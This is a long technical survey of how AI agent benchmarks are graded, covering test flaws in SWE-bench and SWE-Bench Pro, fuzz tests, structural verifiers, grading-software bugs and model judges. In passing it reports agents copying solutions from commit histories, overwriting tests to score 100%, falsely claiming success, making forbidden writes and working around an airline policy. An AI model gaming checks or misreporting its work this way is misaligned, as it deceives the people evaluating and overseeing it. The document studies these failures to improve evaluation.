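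Stricter tests can also cause false failures. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections.

It is less clear that every rejected patch is wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that a reference program includes incidental choices, and that someone has to decide whether a difference from it breaks a real requirement. Yu and colleagues' summary of the Django issue doesn't mention non-text passwords. Calling those 25 patches wrong seems reasonable, but it relies on a requirement the agent had to infer.

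### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives false failures as one of two reasons. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

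- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require a particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions. A working solution that uses another name fails as soon as the tests try to load it.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for things the task didn't request. One original patch fixed three problems in a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
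- **Other faults** account for the remaining 5.1%.

The audit selected tasks that a strong model found hard, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and the audit did not cover all 500.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training. Contamination makes narrow tests even less fair. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. An equally good programmer who had never read those notes would probably fail the tests.

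OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but retracted that advice five months later, in July 2026, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the decision. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with their tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own views before seeing the filter's analysis.

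The agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The faults were overly strict tests, instructions that left out requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little. The engineers chose tests that checked too little as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, some of which could also be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, quotes a separate audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", because a task whose tests check too little is broken but easy to pass.

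Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which leaves 19.7% of tasks failed. The agent-assisted review counted about 23% as broken, even without the tasks whose main fault was lenient tests. Models must therefore have passed some tasks with strict tests or poor instructions, and may have done so by guessing the missing details or remembering the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI has not published its labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra points out, so other researchers can't recalculate scores on the sound tasks.

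### Fuzz tests

A fuzz test generates random inputs, runs the agent's program and a reference program on them, and compares the outputs. The test's author doesn't have to work out each expected result by hand, but must decide what kinds of input to generate.

If a share $p$ of the generated inputs would expose a bug, the chance that $n$ independent inputs all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-p)^n$$

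If each generated input has a 1% chance of exposing the bug ($p=0.01$), five inputs miss it 95% of the time and 500 inputs miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the generator never produces an input that exposes the bug, $p$ is zero and extra inputs don't help.

KernelBench, which tests how well agents write kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), accepted some incorrect ones. Its fuzz tests ran each kernel on arrays of random numbers but never varied the arrays' shape or layout in memory, so a kernel that worked for only one shape could pass every test. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of kernels and found that the tests, as they stood in 2025, had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

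The test inputs must also affect the output. The function relu returns zero for every negative number, so a program that always returns zero would pass any test with only negative inputs.

False failures occur when two programs differ in ways that don't matter. A correct kernel may add numbers in a different order and get a slightly different rounding error, so the author has to set a tolerance. Wu and colleagues add that a difference in output is strongest as evidence when the task allows the input and the requirement determines the right answer.

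### How often correct runs fail

To estimate both kinds of error, researchers can have people label the same runs and calculate two rates:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct passes}}{\text{all passes}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct passes}}{\text{all runs that completed the task}}$$

False passes lower precision, and false failures lower recall. Lù and colleagues measured both by having six experts label 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they failed 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

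These errors affected some agents more than others. On WebArena, GPT-4o's success rate was 42.3% by the experts' judgments and 25.6% by the rules. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 33.3% and 29.5%. GPT-4o therefore ranked above Qwen2.5-VL by the experts' judgments but below it by the rules.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, instead examined 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failed. Two models reviewed all of them, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including every run on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the failing verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

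The 44% is a share of successful runs, whereas the 10.7% is a share of runs the rules failed. Suppose 30 of 100 runs succeed. With the precision and recall above, the rules pass about 20 runs, 3 of them wrongly, and fail the other 80, 13 of them wrongly. Those 13 are about 44% of the successful runs but only 17% of the runs the rules failed. The two studies aren't fully independent, because 93 of the 150 failed runs that Dong and colleagues examined came from Lù and colleagues' collection. Dong and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so their study can't estimate false passes.

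Error rates also depend on the benchmark. In the computer-use audit, WebArena's checks wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, and those in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, wrongly failed 8 of 57. WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in a business application, had no wrong verdicts among 24 failures, and its passes had 100% precision in Lù and colleagues' data. State checks seem to work well when a task has one clear result in a structured database. They did worse on the longer tasks of WorkArena++, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 18.4% according to the experts but 8.1% according to the rules.

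### When the grading software fails

Even a sound rule gives a wrong score if the software around it doesn't apply it properly. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this on HAL, which had tested nine models on tau-bench's airline tasks with two kinds of controlling software. One, called Tool-Calling, was specific to tau-bench. The other, called Generalist, was for general use and scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks that involve the database. The gap arose like this:

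1. tau-bench grades a run only after a formal ending, such as a transfer to a human or a stop signal from the simulated customer.
2. The Generalist often finished its work, sent a closing message and exited.
3. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never ran.
4. The software stored a score of zero.

The grader had scored 98% of the Tool-Calling runs but only 51% of the Generalist's. Liu graded the rest by replaying the agent's actions and applying the benchmark's rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the overall gap between the two disappeared, although the Generalist still scored lower with seven of the nine models.

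Most of that gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, so it partly reflects the do-nothing flaw. The evidence is stronger for tasks that require a database change, where the Generalist rose from 0.28 to 0.33 and each of the 23 newly passing runs contained the required change.

Leaving ungraded runs out of the average would not solve the problem, because how a run ends depends on what the agent did. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader reached. Readers would have noticed the problem immediately if the score had been reported as "0.30, with 51% graded".

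The grader had also contaminated the records by replaying the correct actions through the same software the agent had used, which added them to the agent's list of actions. This affected 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the full correct sequence. A criterion such as "the agent looked up the booking" would pass on those records.

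Grading old runs with new software can cause further errors. Version 1.0.0 of tau2-bench changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved runs, 77 verdicts changed, and models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points. In the telecom tasks, the software misread the type of four files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still finished and printed a result. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problems on their leaderboard and added warnings in October 2026, but they did not change the published scores.

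### The case for deterministic checks

Despite these errors, deterministic checks have the advantage of being repeatable as long as the environment stays fixed. When Liu reran the tau-bench grader on 1,951 runs it had already graded, it returned the same result every time. A test with a time limit, however, may fail on a slow computer. If a verdict changes, the cause must be a change in the code, the data or the environment, and someone can look for it.

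People can also inspect the rules. Anyone who reads the test that imports `get_annotation` can see why good patches fail it, correct the test, and apply it to every saved patch. Good checks take a lot of work to write. Dong, Zhan and Hu note that each OSWorld evaluator took twice as much effort to build as the task itself. But running a finished check usually costs little, and strengthening tests with SWE-ABS cost only about $5 per task.

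An agent's false claims are also less likely to affect a code check than a model judge. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded. A model judge accepted the claim, but code that read the filter setting would have detected the failure. None of the 12 model judges in their study had a precision above 70%, compared with 83.8% for the rules, though the judges had much higher recall. Those judges used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

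An agent may still be able to tamper with a check. In the version of SWE-Lancer that Zhu and colleagues audited, the test files were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them with a test that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. The tests therefore need to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

Authors can catch many of these faults by trying a check on runs whose correct verdict they already know. For the booking task, the check should pass a reference run that refuses and explains, or one that moves the trip with the customer's consent. It should fail a run that does nothing, or one that cancels the booking and then denies doing so. Buchanan and colleagues also rerun the reference solution after release, which can reveal when a change in a website or software package has broken a task.

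## Structural verifiers that check relations and actions

A structural verifier is a rule that checks for something all correct results have in common, such as "the new date is later than the old one" or "the total equals the sum of its parts". It is useful when storing every acceptable result for an exact-state check would be impractical, as when an agent can move a trip to any of forty dates or lay out a spreadsheet in many ways. The rule can apply to the product the agent delivers, to a value that a model first extracts from the agent's text, or to the actions the agent took. The literature has no settled name for this kind of check.

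### Rules about the product

The simplest rule checks that required fields are present, but not that their contents are correct. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade answers. During training, the model earned a format reward only if its output was valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data) and every required field had the right type of content. Before training, 98.6% of its outputs already followed the required structure, but it handled only 71.7% of the criteria correctly.

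Relations between values are more informative. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench-2.0*, had agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. One task requires a company forecast that runs daily for ten years, with every monthly and yearly figure derived from the daily ones. If $c_d$ is the cost on day $d$, the cost for month $m$ must be

$$M_m=\sum_{d\in m}c_d$$

A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that divides the yearly $36,500 by twelve gets $3,041.67 for both months and breaks the rule. The rule doesn't need a stored figure for any month, so it works for any daily cost. For the same reason, it also passes a workbook in which the agent typed $10 a day instead of $100 but added everything up correctly.

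Poeltl and colleagues also check where a number came from. Their accuracy criterion combines an exact check with a structural one. It compares the agent's answers with stored ones, but rejects a numerical answer that the agent typed in directly, even if it is right, because nobody can tell whether the workbook calculated it.

Code can't easily check all of a spreadsheet's structure. In MBABench-2.0, fixed rules decide only 20 of the 129 criteria and a model judge decides the other 109, partly because acceptable layouts vary. For example, a number's unit may be one, two or three cells away from it. The benchmark's main measure is the pass rate, and a workbook passes only if every answer is correct and it breaks few of the other criteria. Because many agents pass no tasks at all, Poeltl and colleagues also report a weighted score, but this can give an agent credit for structure that was already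 in the input workbook. An agent that returned the workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%.

Some agents built error checks that didn't work. One workbook had a master flag that showed "OK" unless a check showed "FAIL", so it still showed "OK" when a check returned an error value such as #VALUE!. Dozens of workbooks had flags with this kind of fault. A criterion that only required a flag would pass all of them. A better test is to break something in the workbook and see whether the flag changes.

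Structural rules can also describe changes to a database. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, compares the data before and after the run. For each expected change, the author specifies whether the agent should add, delete or update a record, in which table, under what conditions, and how many times. For a change of travel date, the rule could be "exactly one booking updated, with a date later than the original". Any other change reduces the task's score to zero, unless it affects only fields the author has exempted.

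That last rule matters because a check limited to the fields named in the task can miss damage elsewhere. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 20 cases in which agents damaged records during one task. In 18 of them, the agent didn't change the status field but edited another field, such as the description or the closing notes. The benchmark's own verifier scored all 18 as successes, while a comparison of the whole database revealed the damage.

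### Extraction followed by a rule

An agent might give a fee as "$75", "75 dollars" or "seventy-five dollars". Code that searches for one wording will miss the others, but a language model can find the amount in any of them. Yu and colleagues therefore divide the work between a model and code:

1. The rubric stores the type of value to check and the correct value, called the target.
2. A language model, the extractor, reads the question, the answer and the criterion, and copies out the value given in the answer.
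3. Code compares that value with the target.

In symbols, for a question $x$, an answer $y$, a criterion $d$, a verifier $V$ and a target $z$:

$$\hat a=E(x,y,d,V),\qquad s=V(\hat a,z)$$

The extractor $E$ produces the value $\hat a$, and the code produces the score $s$. The first equation omits the target $z$ so that the extractor can't copy it. The extractor also doesn't receive the images that the questions are about, because it might work out the answer itself and credit it to the response.

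The library has six verifiers:

| Value | What the code compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Similarity of wording, from 0 to 1, with options such as ignoring capitals | "export volume" and "Export Volume" |
| Expression | Whether two expressions are mathematically equal | 2/3 and 4/6 |
| Time | Whether two dates or times are equal, given the format of each | 6:15 pm and 18:15 |
| List | The items in two lists | Two model numbers against a target of three |
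| Box | How much rectangles drawn on an image overlap | The outline of an object |
| Point | How close together points on an image are | The position of an object |

Yu and colleagues forbid rubric writers from presenting a judgment as an extracted value. If a criterion asked the extractor whether the answer correctly describes a man's hat and position, and the code only checked that the extractor returned "true", the model would be making the whole decision.

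In one example, the question is which part of a coal-fired power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The answer explains the process at length and mentions "the main heat exchange vessel", but never names the boiler. The extractor found no value, so the code gave no credit. A model judge gave full credit because the description matched what a boiler does.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. Removing the code verifiers raised the rate of undeserved credit from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never reached a conclusion, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers designed to fool the grader. Accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed (95.0% with the verifiers and 95.3% without). Letting the model see everything, including the targets, raised the two error rates to 15.7% and 22.4%.

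These gains are modest, and the extractor can still make mistakes. Criteria that used extraction had a false-pass rate of 21.4% on the answers designed to fool it. The tests used single answers to questions about images, whereas in an agent's run the extractor might have to find the right fee among several in a long conversation.

### Expected and observed changes

Rules about a run are checked against the agent's tool calls. They can forbid an action, require one, or require two in a certain order. *NOMOS* (2026), for example, measures policy violations by applying 16 hand-written airline rules and 11 retail rules to every recorded call that changes data. Two of the retail rules were added after an audit, so even a short list can be incomplete at first.

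The short rule in Im's study, the boundary evaluator, is much simpler. It compares expected with observed changes to the data, which Im calls writes, so there are four possible results:

| | The agent changed the data | The agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The task calls for a change** | Correct action: pass | Missed action: fail |
| **The task calls for no change** | Premature commitment: fail | Correct refusal: pass |

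Im compared this rule with tau2-bench's scoring, a model judge, and the same judge given the policy document. Each of two agent models attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks three times under each of four arrangements of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 runs.

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, evaluated each run twice and reached the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs (95% confidence interval 49.6% to 62.7%). It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

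To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the stored answers. They labelled each run separately for Im's three meanings of success. They disagreed on at least one label in 62 runs and settled the disagreements in a meeting. The next table shows how often each evaluator's pass or fail matched the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

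| Evaluator | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Model judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On policy compliance, no evaluator did better than always answering "yes". The two people also found it hard, agreeing on only 74.2% of runs even after a meeting to clarify the criterion.

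The sample included 11 forbidden writes, in which the agent changed data it should have left alone. Im also had stronger models judge the 120 runs, this time with full transcripts:

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
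| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

On the main experiment's shortened transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11 with or without the policy. The policy made GPT-5.6 Sol much stricter, so it caught every forbidden write but also failed most of the fully correct runs.

### How much the minimal rule achieves

The boundary evaluator's perfect result on the 11 cases follows almost by definition. Im counted a run as a forbidden write if the human label was "wrong decision" and the agent had made an unexpected change under the benchmark. The evaluator fails every run with such a change, so it could not have missed any of the 11.

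People found a wrong decision about changing the data in 53 of the 120 runs. The boundary evaluator caught 24 of these, while the benchmark's own scoring caught 40. In 25 of the 29 that the evaluator missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong contents or at the wrong time. The evaluator also marked as failures 6 of the 67 runs in which the decision was right.

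The judges had a harder job because nobody told them whether the task called for a change. Im suggests that a deployed service could specify this for each type of request. That would work for requests that never change data, such as questions about baggage. But whether to cancel the $310 ticket depends on when the customer bought it and whether the flight is running, so knowing that the request is a cancellation isn't enough. A person or program has to apply the policy first, which is most of what the evaluator was supposed to do.

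Eleven cases is also a very small sample. If the cases were independent, a judge that passed all 11 could have a true pass rate as low as 72% (the lower end of a 95% interval). GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 without the policy, so its true pass rate could be anywhere from 23% to 83%. The cases came from customer-service tasks in one benchmark, and all the judges came from one company.

The rule's labels did help diagnose faults in the safeguards. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 58 of 300 airline runs and 2 of 240 retail runs, and the safeguards did not significantly reduce these rates. In one retail run, a safeguard blocked a legitimate change to an order, which the boundary evaluator labelled a missed action. Im traced the problem to software that cut tool results to 800 characters, which removed the order's status at character 950.

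### Policy violations behind a correct final state

An agent can also make the right change without checking whether the policy allows it. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket and says they bought it this morning, and the agent cancels it without looking up the booking. If the customer was telling the truth, the final database is correct, and both the benchmark's scoring and the boundary evaluator pass the run, even though the agent would also have canceled the ticket if the customer had been lying.

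Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, looked for runs like this in a corrected version of tau2-bench's airline tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. A model turns the written policy into guard code for each tool that changes data. The guard for cancellations, for example, looks up the purchase time.
2. For each change the agent made, the detector runs the guard code and notes what information it needs.
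3. It searches the agent's earlier tool calls for that lookup, or for another that returns the same information.
4. If there was no such lookup but the final state is correct, the run is a near miss.

Six models each made 200 runs. Near misses accounted for 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent used a data-changing tool. GPT-5-chat, for example, had 17 near misses in 98 such runs.

The detector's accuracy depends on which model writes its search code. One of the researchers checked about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7%. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 identified exactly those runs, while code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% to 20%, mostly because it overlooked lookups that the agent had made. Rabinovich and colleagues used Claude's code for their main results. Agents most often skipped looking up the flight's status, which used one of two tools the researchers had added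 to the benchmark, so the near-miss rate might be different on the original tasks.

Other studies get very different rates because they count different things:

- *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual changes in successful runs. With a standard agent, 25.4% of changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked a required lookup.
- *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses a broader set of requirements, including some about communication with the user. About 27% of GPT-5's successes broke at least one, compared with 76% to 78% for a Mistral model.
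- *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 runs (83%) with perfect benchmark scores. A common one was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the instructions but need not affect the result.

A violation rate therefore means little without the list of rules used to measure it, and people may disagree about the rules themselves. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline run in which the agent upgraded a ticket to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. *Soteria* calls this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the benchmark gave full credit because the final database matched the one produced by its stored solution. Since that comparison covers the whole database, the stored solution probably includes the upgrade too. If so, the benchmark's designers read the policy differently, and anyone writing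 a structural rule for this case would have to choose between the two readings.

### One run under two checks

Suppose a customer of the invented airline asks to move a trip to a flight on 14 June and accepts the $75 fee. The policy requires the agent to check that the new flight is open for booking before making a change. The run goes like this:

1. The agent looks up the customer's booking.
2. Without checking the new flight, it calls the change tool and enters 15 June by mistake. That flight happens to be open, so the change goes through.
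3. It charges $75 and tells the customer that the trip has been moved.

The exact-state check compares the database with a stored version in which the trip is on 14 June and the fee is $75. The structural check has three rules: exactly one booking changes and its new date is later than the old one, the fee is $75, and the agent looks up the new flight's status before the change. Correcting one mistake at a time shows which check detects it:

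| Version of the run | Exact-state check | Structural check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date, flight status not checked | Fail | Fail |
| Right date, flight status not checked | Pass | Fail |
| Wrong date, flight status checked | Fail | Pass |

The exact-state check misses the skipped lookup because a lookup doesn't change the database. The structural check misses the wrong date because 15 June is also later than the original date. Adding the rule "the new date is 14 June" would catch the wrong date, but it would write the expected answer into the check. If the customer had asked for any flight that week, 15 June would have been correct, and the exact-state check would have failed it.

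## Language models as judges of rubric criteria

Suppose the airline also requires its agents to explain the $75 change fee clearly before the customer accepts it. Neither check on the changed trip covers this, but a model judge can read the exchange and decide whether the explanation was clear. How far to trust its verdict depends mostly on the evidence it has and the kind of criterion it applies.

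### How a judge reaches a verdict

To grade one criterion, the software around a judge typically does four things:

1. It puts the task, some evidence about the run and the criterion into a prompt.
2. It adds rules for deciding, such as accepting different wording but not partial answers.
3. It asks the model for a verdict and a short justification.
4. It converts the verdict to 1 or 0, or asks again if the reply is unusable.

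*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses typical judge prompts. For a research report, the judge gets the question, the report and one criterion, and must begin its reply with "yes" or "no". For a coding run, it gets the whole trajectory and returns "success" or "fail".

Designs differ most in the evidence they supply. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* compares four open-source judges, each with a different design:

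| Judge | What it works from | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | The trajectory alone, with every tool call and result | How the finished file looks or calculates |
| Archipelago | A list of changed files and the text extracted from them | Layout, formulas and effects outside the files |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files that it finds and reads by following a fixed workflow | Anything that calls for a step outside the workflow |
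| Gandalf | The agent's files and tools, with a free choice of what to open and run | Whatever it doesn't think to check |

A rubric for a financial spreadsheet might include the criterion "changing the growth rate changes the company's valuation". Autorubric would have to infer the answer from the code the agent used to build the workbook. Archipelago would have the extracted numbers, but perhaps not the formulas that connect them. Gandalf could open the workbook, change the rate and recalculate the valuation.

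A judge with that much freedom could alter the work it is grading. Gandalf therefore starts only after the run ends, works on a temporary copy of the files, and has its own restricted user account.

### Four designs on investment-banking work

The study tests these judges on BankerVerifierBench, a set of 24 tasks drawn at random from a benchmark of junior bankers' work. A task takes a banker five hours on average and might require a valuation model and a slide deck. Each task has one run, by Gemini 2.5 Pro or GLM-5, and a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria, for a total of 2,464 criteria. Two practising investment bankers independently checked the original files against every criterion. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (a kappa of 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected any wrong labels.

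By the final labels, the agents met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that always answers "met" would be right two-thirds of the time without finding a single fault. The study's main measure is therefore F1 for unmet criteria. It combines precision $P$, the share of "unmet" verdicts that are right, with recall $R$, the share of unmet criteria that the judge finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In an average pass over the 24 tasks, Gandalf identified 716 of the 831 unmet criteria and wrongly marked 111 met criteria as unmet. Its precision was 0.866, its recall 0.862 and its F1 0.864.

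The next table gives the simpler error rate and the cost of one pass over each dataset. All four judges used Gemini 3 Flash. The last two columns come from a second dataset of personal-productivity tasks.

| Judge | Wrong verdicts, banking | Cost | Wrong verdicts, productivity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
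| Autorubric | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

Three of the four judges cost more than the 24 banking runs they judged, which cost $14.36 to produce. Autorubric is expensive on long runs because it resends the whole trajectory for every criterion. With GPT-5.4 as its model, one task cost $189, and the researchers stopped the test. Gandalf grades about half a rubric in one session, so it can reuse what it read in a file.

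The team that ran this comparison also built Gandalf and wrote banking guidance for it, while the other three judges used their own standard prompts. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf's lead over Archipelago on banking work is too small to be statistically clear (F1 of 0.864 against 0.852). The lead is much larger with GPT-5.4 (0.892 against 0.765), mainly because Archipelago rejected far more criteria that the bankers had accepted when it used that model.

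The best reassurance comes from RewardKit, a judge that another team developed separately at about the same time. Like Gandalf, it is an agent that opens files and chooses its own checks. With each of four models, RewardKit's F1 on the banking tasks was within 0.012 of Gandalf's, and it cost 24% to 44% less. These results are better evidence for this kind of judge than for Gandalf in particular. Gandalf's team ran these tests too, but the banking data are public, so anyone can repeat them.

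### Which checks the judges got wrong

The error rates for banking varied a lot with what the judge had to do. These are five of the nine types of check in the study:

| Type of check | Gandalf | Archipelago | Autorubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a figure with the brief or source data | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
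| Assess disclosures and narrative | 10.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Follow a value across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Inspect fonts, layout and branding | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |

Gandalf's ability to run code probably helped with recalculation. It didn't help with following a value from one sheet to another, which was hard for all four judges. A given judge's scores would be noisier on a rubric full of presentation criteria than on one full of criteria about figures.

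The 24 productivity tasks, from an environment called OpenClaw, include managing a calendar and sending messages, and have 396 criteria in total. Archipelago's error rate doubled on these tasks, and it rejected 74 more properly met criteria per pass than Gandalf did, probably because a list of changed files is poor evidence of whether an agent sent a message. Autorubric did well, probably because the trajectory records the call that sends a message. At less than a fifth of Gandalf's cost, Autorubric might be the better choice for this kind of work. The OpenClaw data are private, so nobody outside the team can check these figures.

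The researchers also tested Gandalf on the banking tasks with and without its guidance, and with and without extra tools for looking up market data and company filings. F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 in all four combinations, and no difference was statistically clear. Guidance made the judge stricter, so it found more faults but raised more false alarms. The extra tools may have been redundant because the agents had already saved the data they looked up, and many criteria include the expected figure. Gandalf could open files and run code in every combination, so the experiment doesn't measure how much those abilities contribute.

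A newer model didn't always judge better. Gandalf's F1 was 0.892 with GPT-5.4 and 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol. GPT-6.1-Sol wrongly accepted 92 fewer criteria per pass than Gemini 3 Flash and wrongly rejected 155 more, although their F1 scores did not clearly differ. Two judges with similar accuracy can therefore give the same agent quite different scores.

### Research reports and coding runs

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench to test the model used as a judge rather than the system around it. Each of its 2,458 instances pairs one criterion with a fixed piece of work. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern coding runs, which average 49,400. Hired annotators and an internal group labelled every instance separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then settled the disagreements.

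They score judges by balanced accuracy, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight:

$$\text{BAcc}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met criteria passed}}{\text{all met criteria}}+\frac{\text{unmet criteria failed}}{\text{all unmet criteria}}\right)$$

The agents met 698 of the 843 coding criteria. A judge that passed everything would have an ordinary accuracy of 83%, but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The overall scores below average the balanced accuracy (in percent) across four types of criterion, for six of the 18 models:

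| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best models are close to the human reference, which averages two quite different groups. On coding runs, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2, with GPT-5.4 between the two. The comparison also favours the humans, because the final labels started from their own.

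A judge's overall score doesn't show which types of criterion it judges less well. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 for criteria about format but 86.4 for those about reasoning. On coding runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 for planning but 72.1 for tool use. GLM-5.1 had the highest score of all 18 models on whether the agent did what the user asked (87.1), but scored only 75.3 on planning. Someone choosing a judge should look at its scores on the types of criterion their own rubric contains.

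The leading judges also make different mistakes. The errors of three of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs. A panel of different models could therefore correct many individual errors. Asking the same model several times helps less. If a judge is right with probability $p$ each time, a majority of three votes is right with probability

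$$P_3=p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

When a single vote is correct with probability $p$ = 0.8, the majority of three independent votes is correct with probability 0.896. When $p$ is 0.3, three votes lower the probability to 0.216, because voting reinforces a mistake the judge usually makes. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria in this test. Compared with a single vote, its score was 0.6 points higher with three votes and 3.6 points lower with nine.

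Grading several criteria in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. In RuVerBench, Kimi K2.6's score fell by 19.7 points and GLM-5.1's by 35.4 when they graded five coding criteria per call. Gandalf's F1, however, was slightly higher with 16 criteria per session than with 4. Gandalf can return to the files for each criterion, while the judges in RuVerBench have to grade all the criteria in a single reply.

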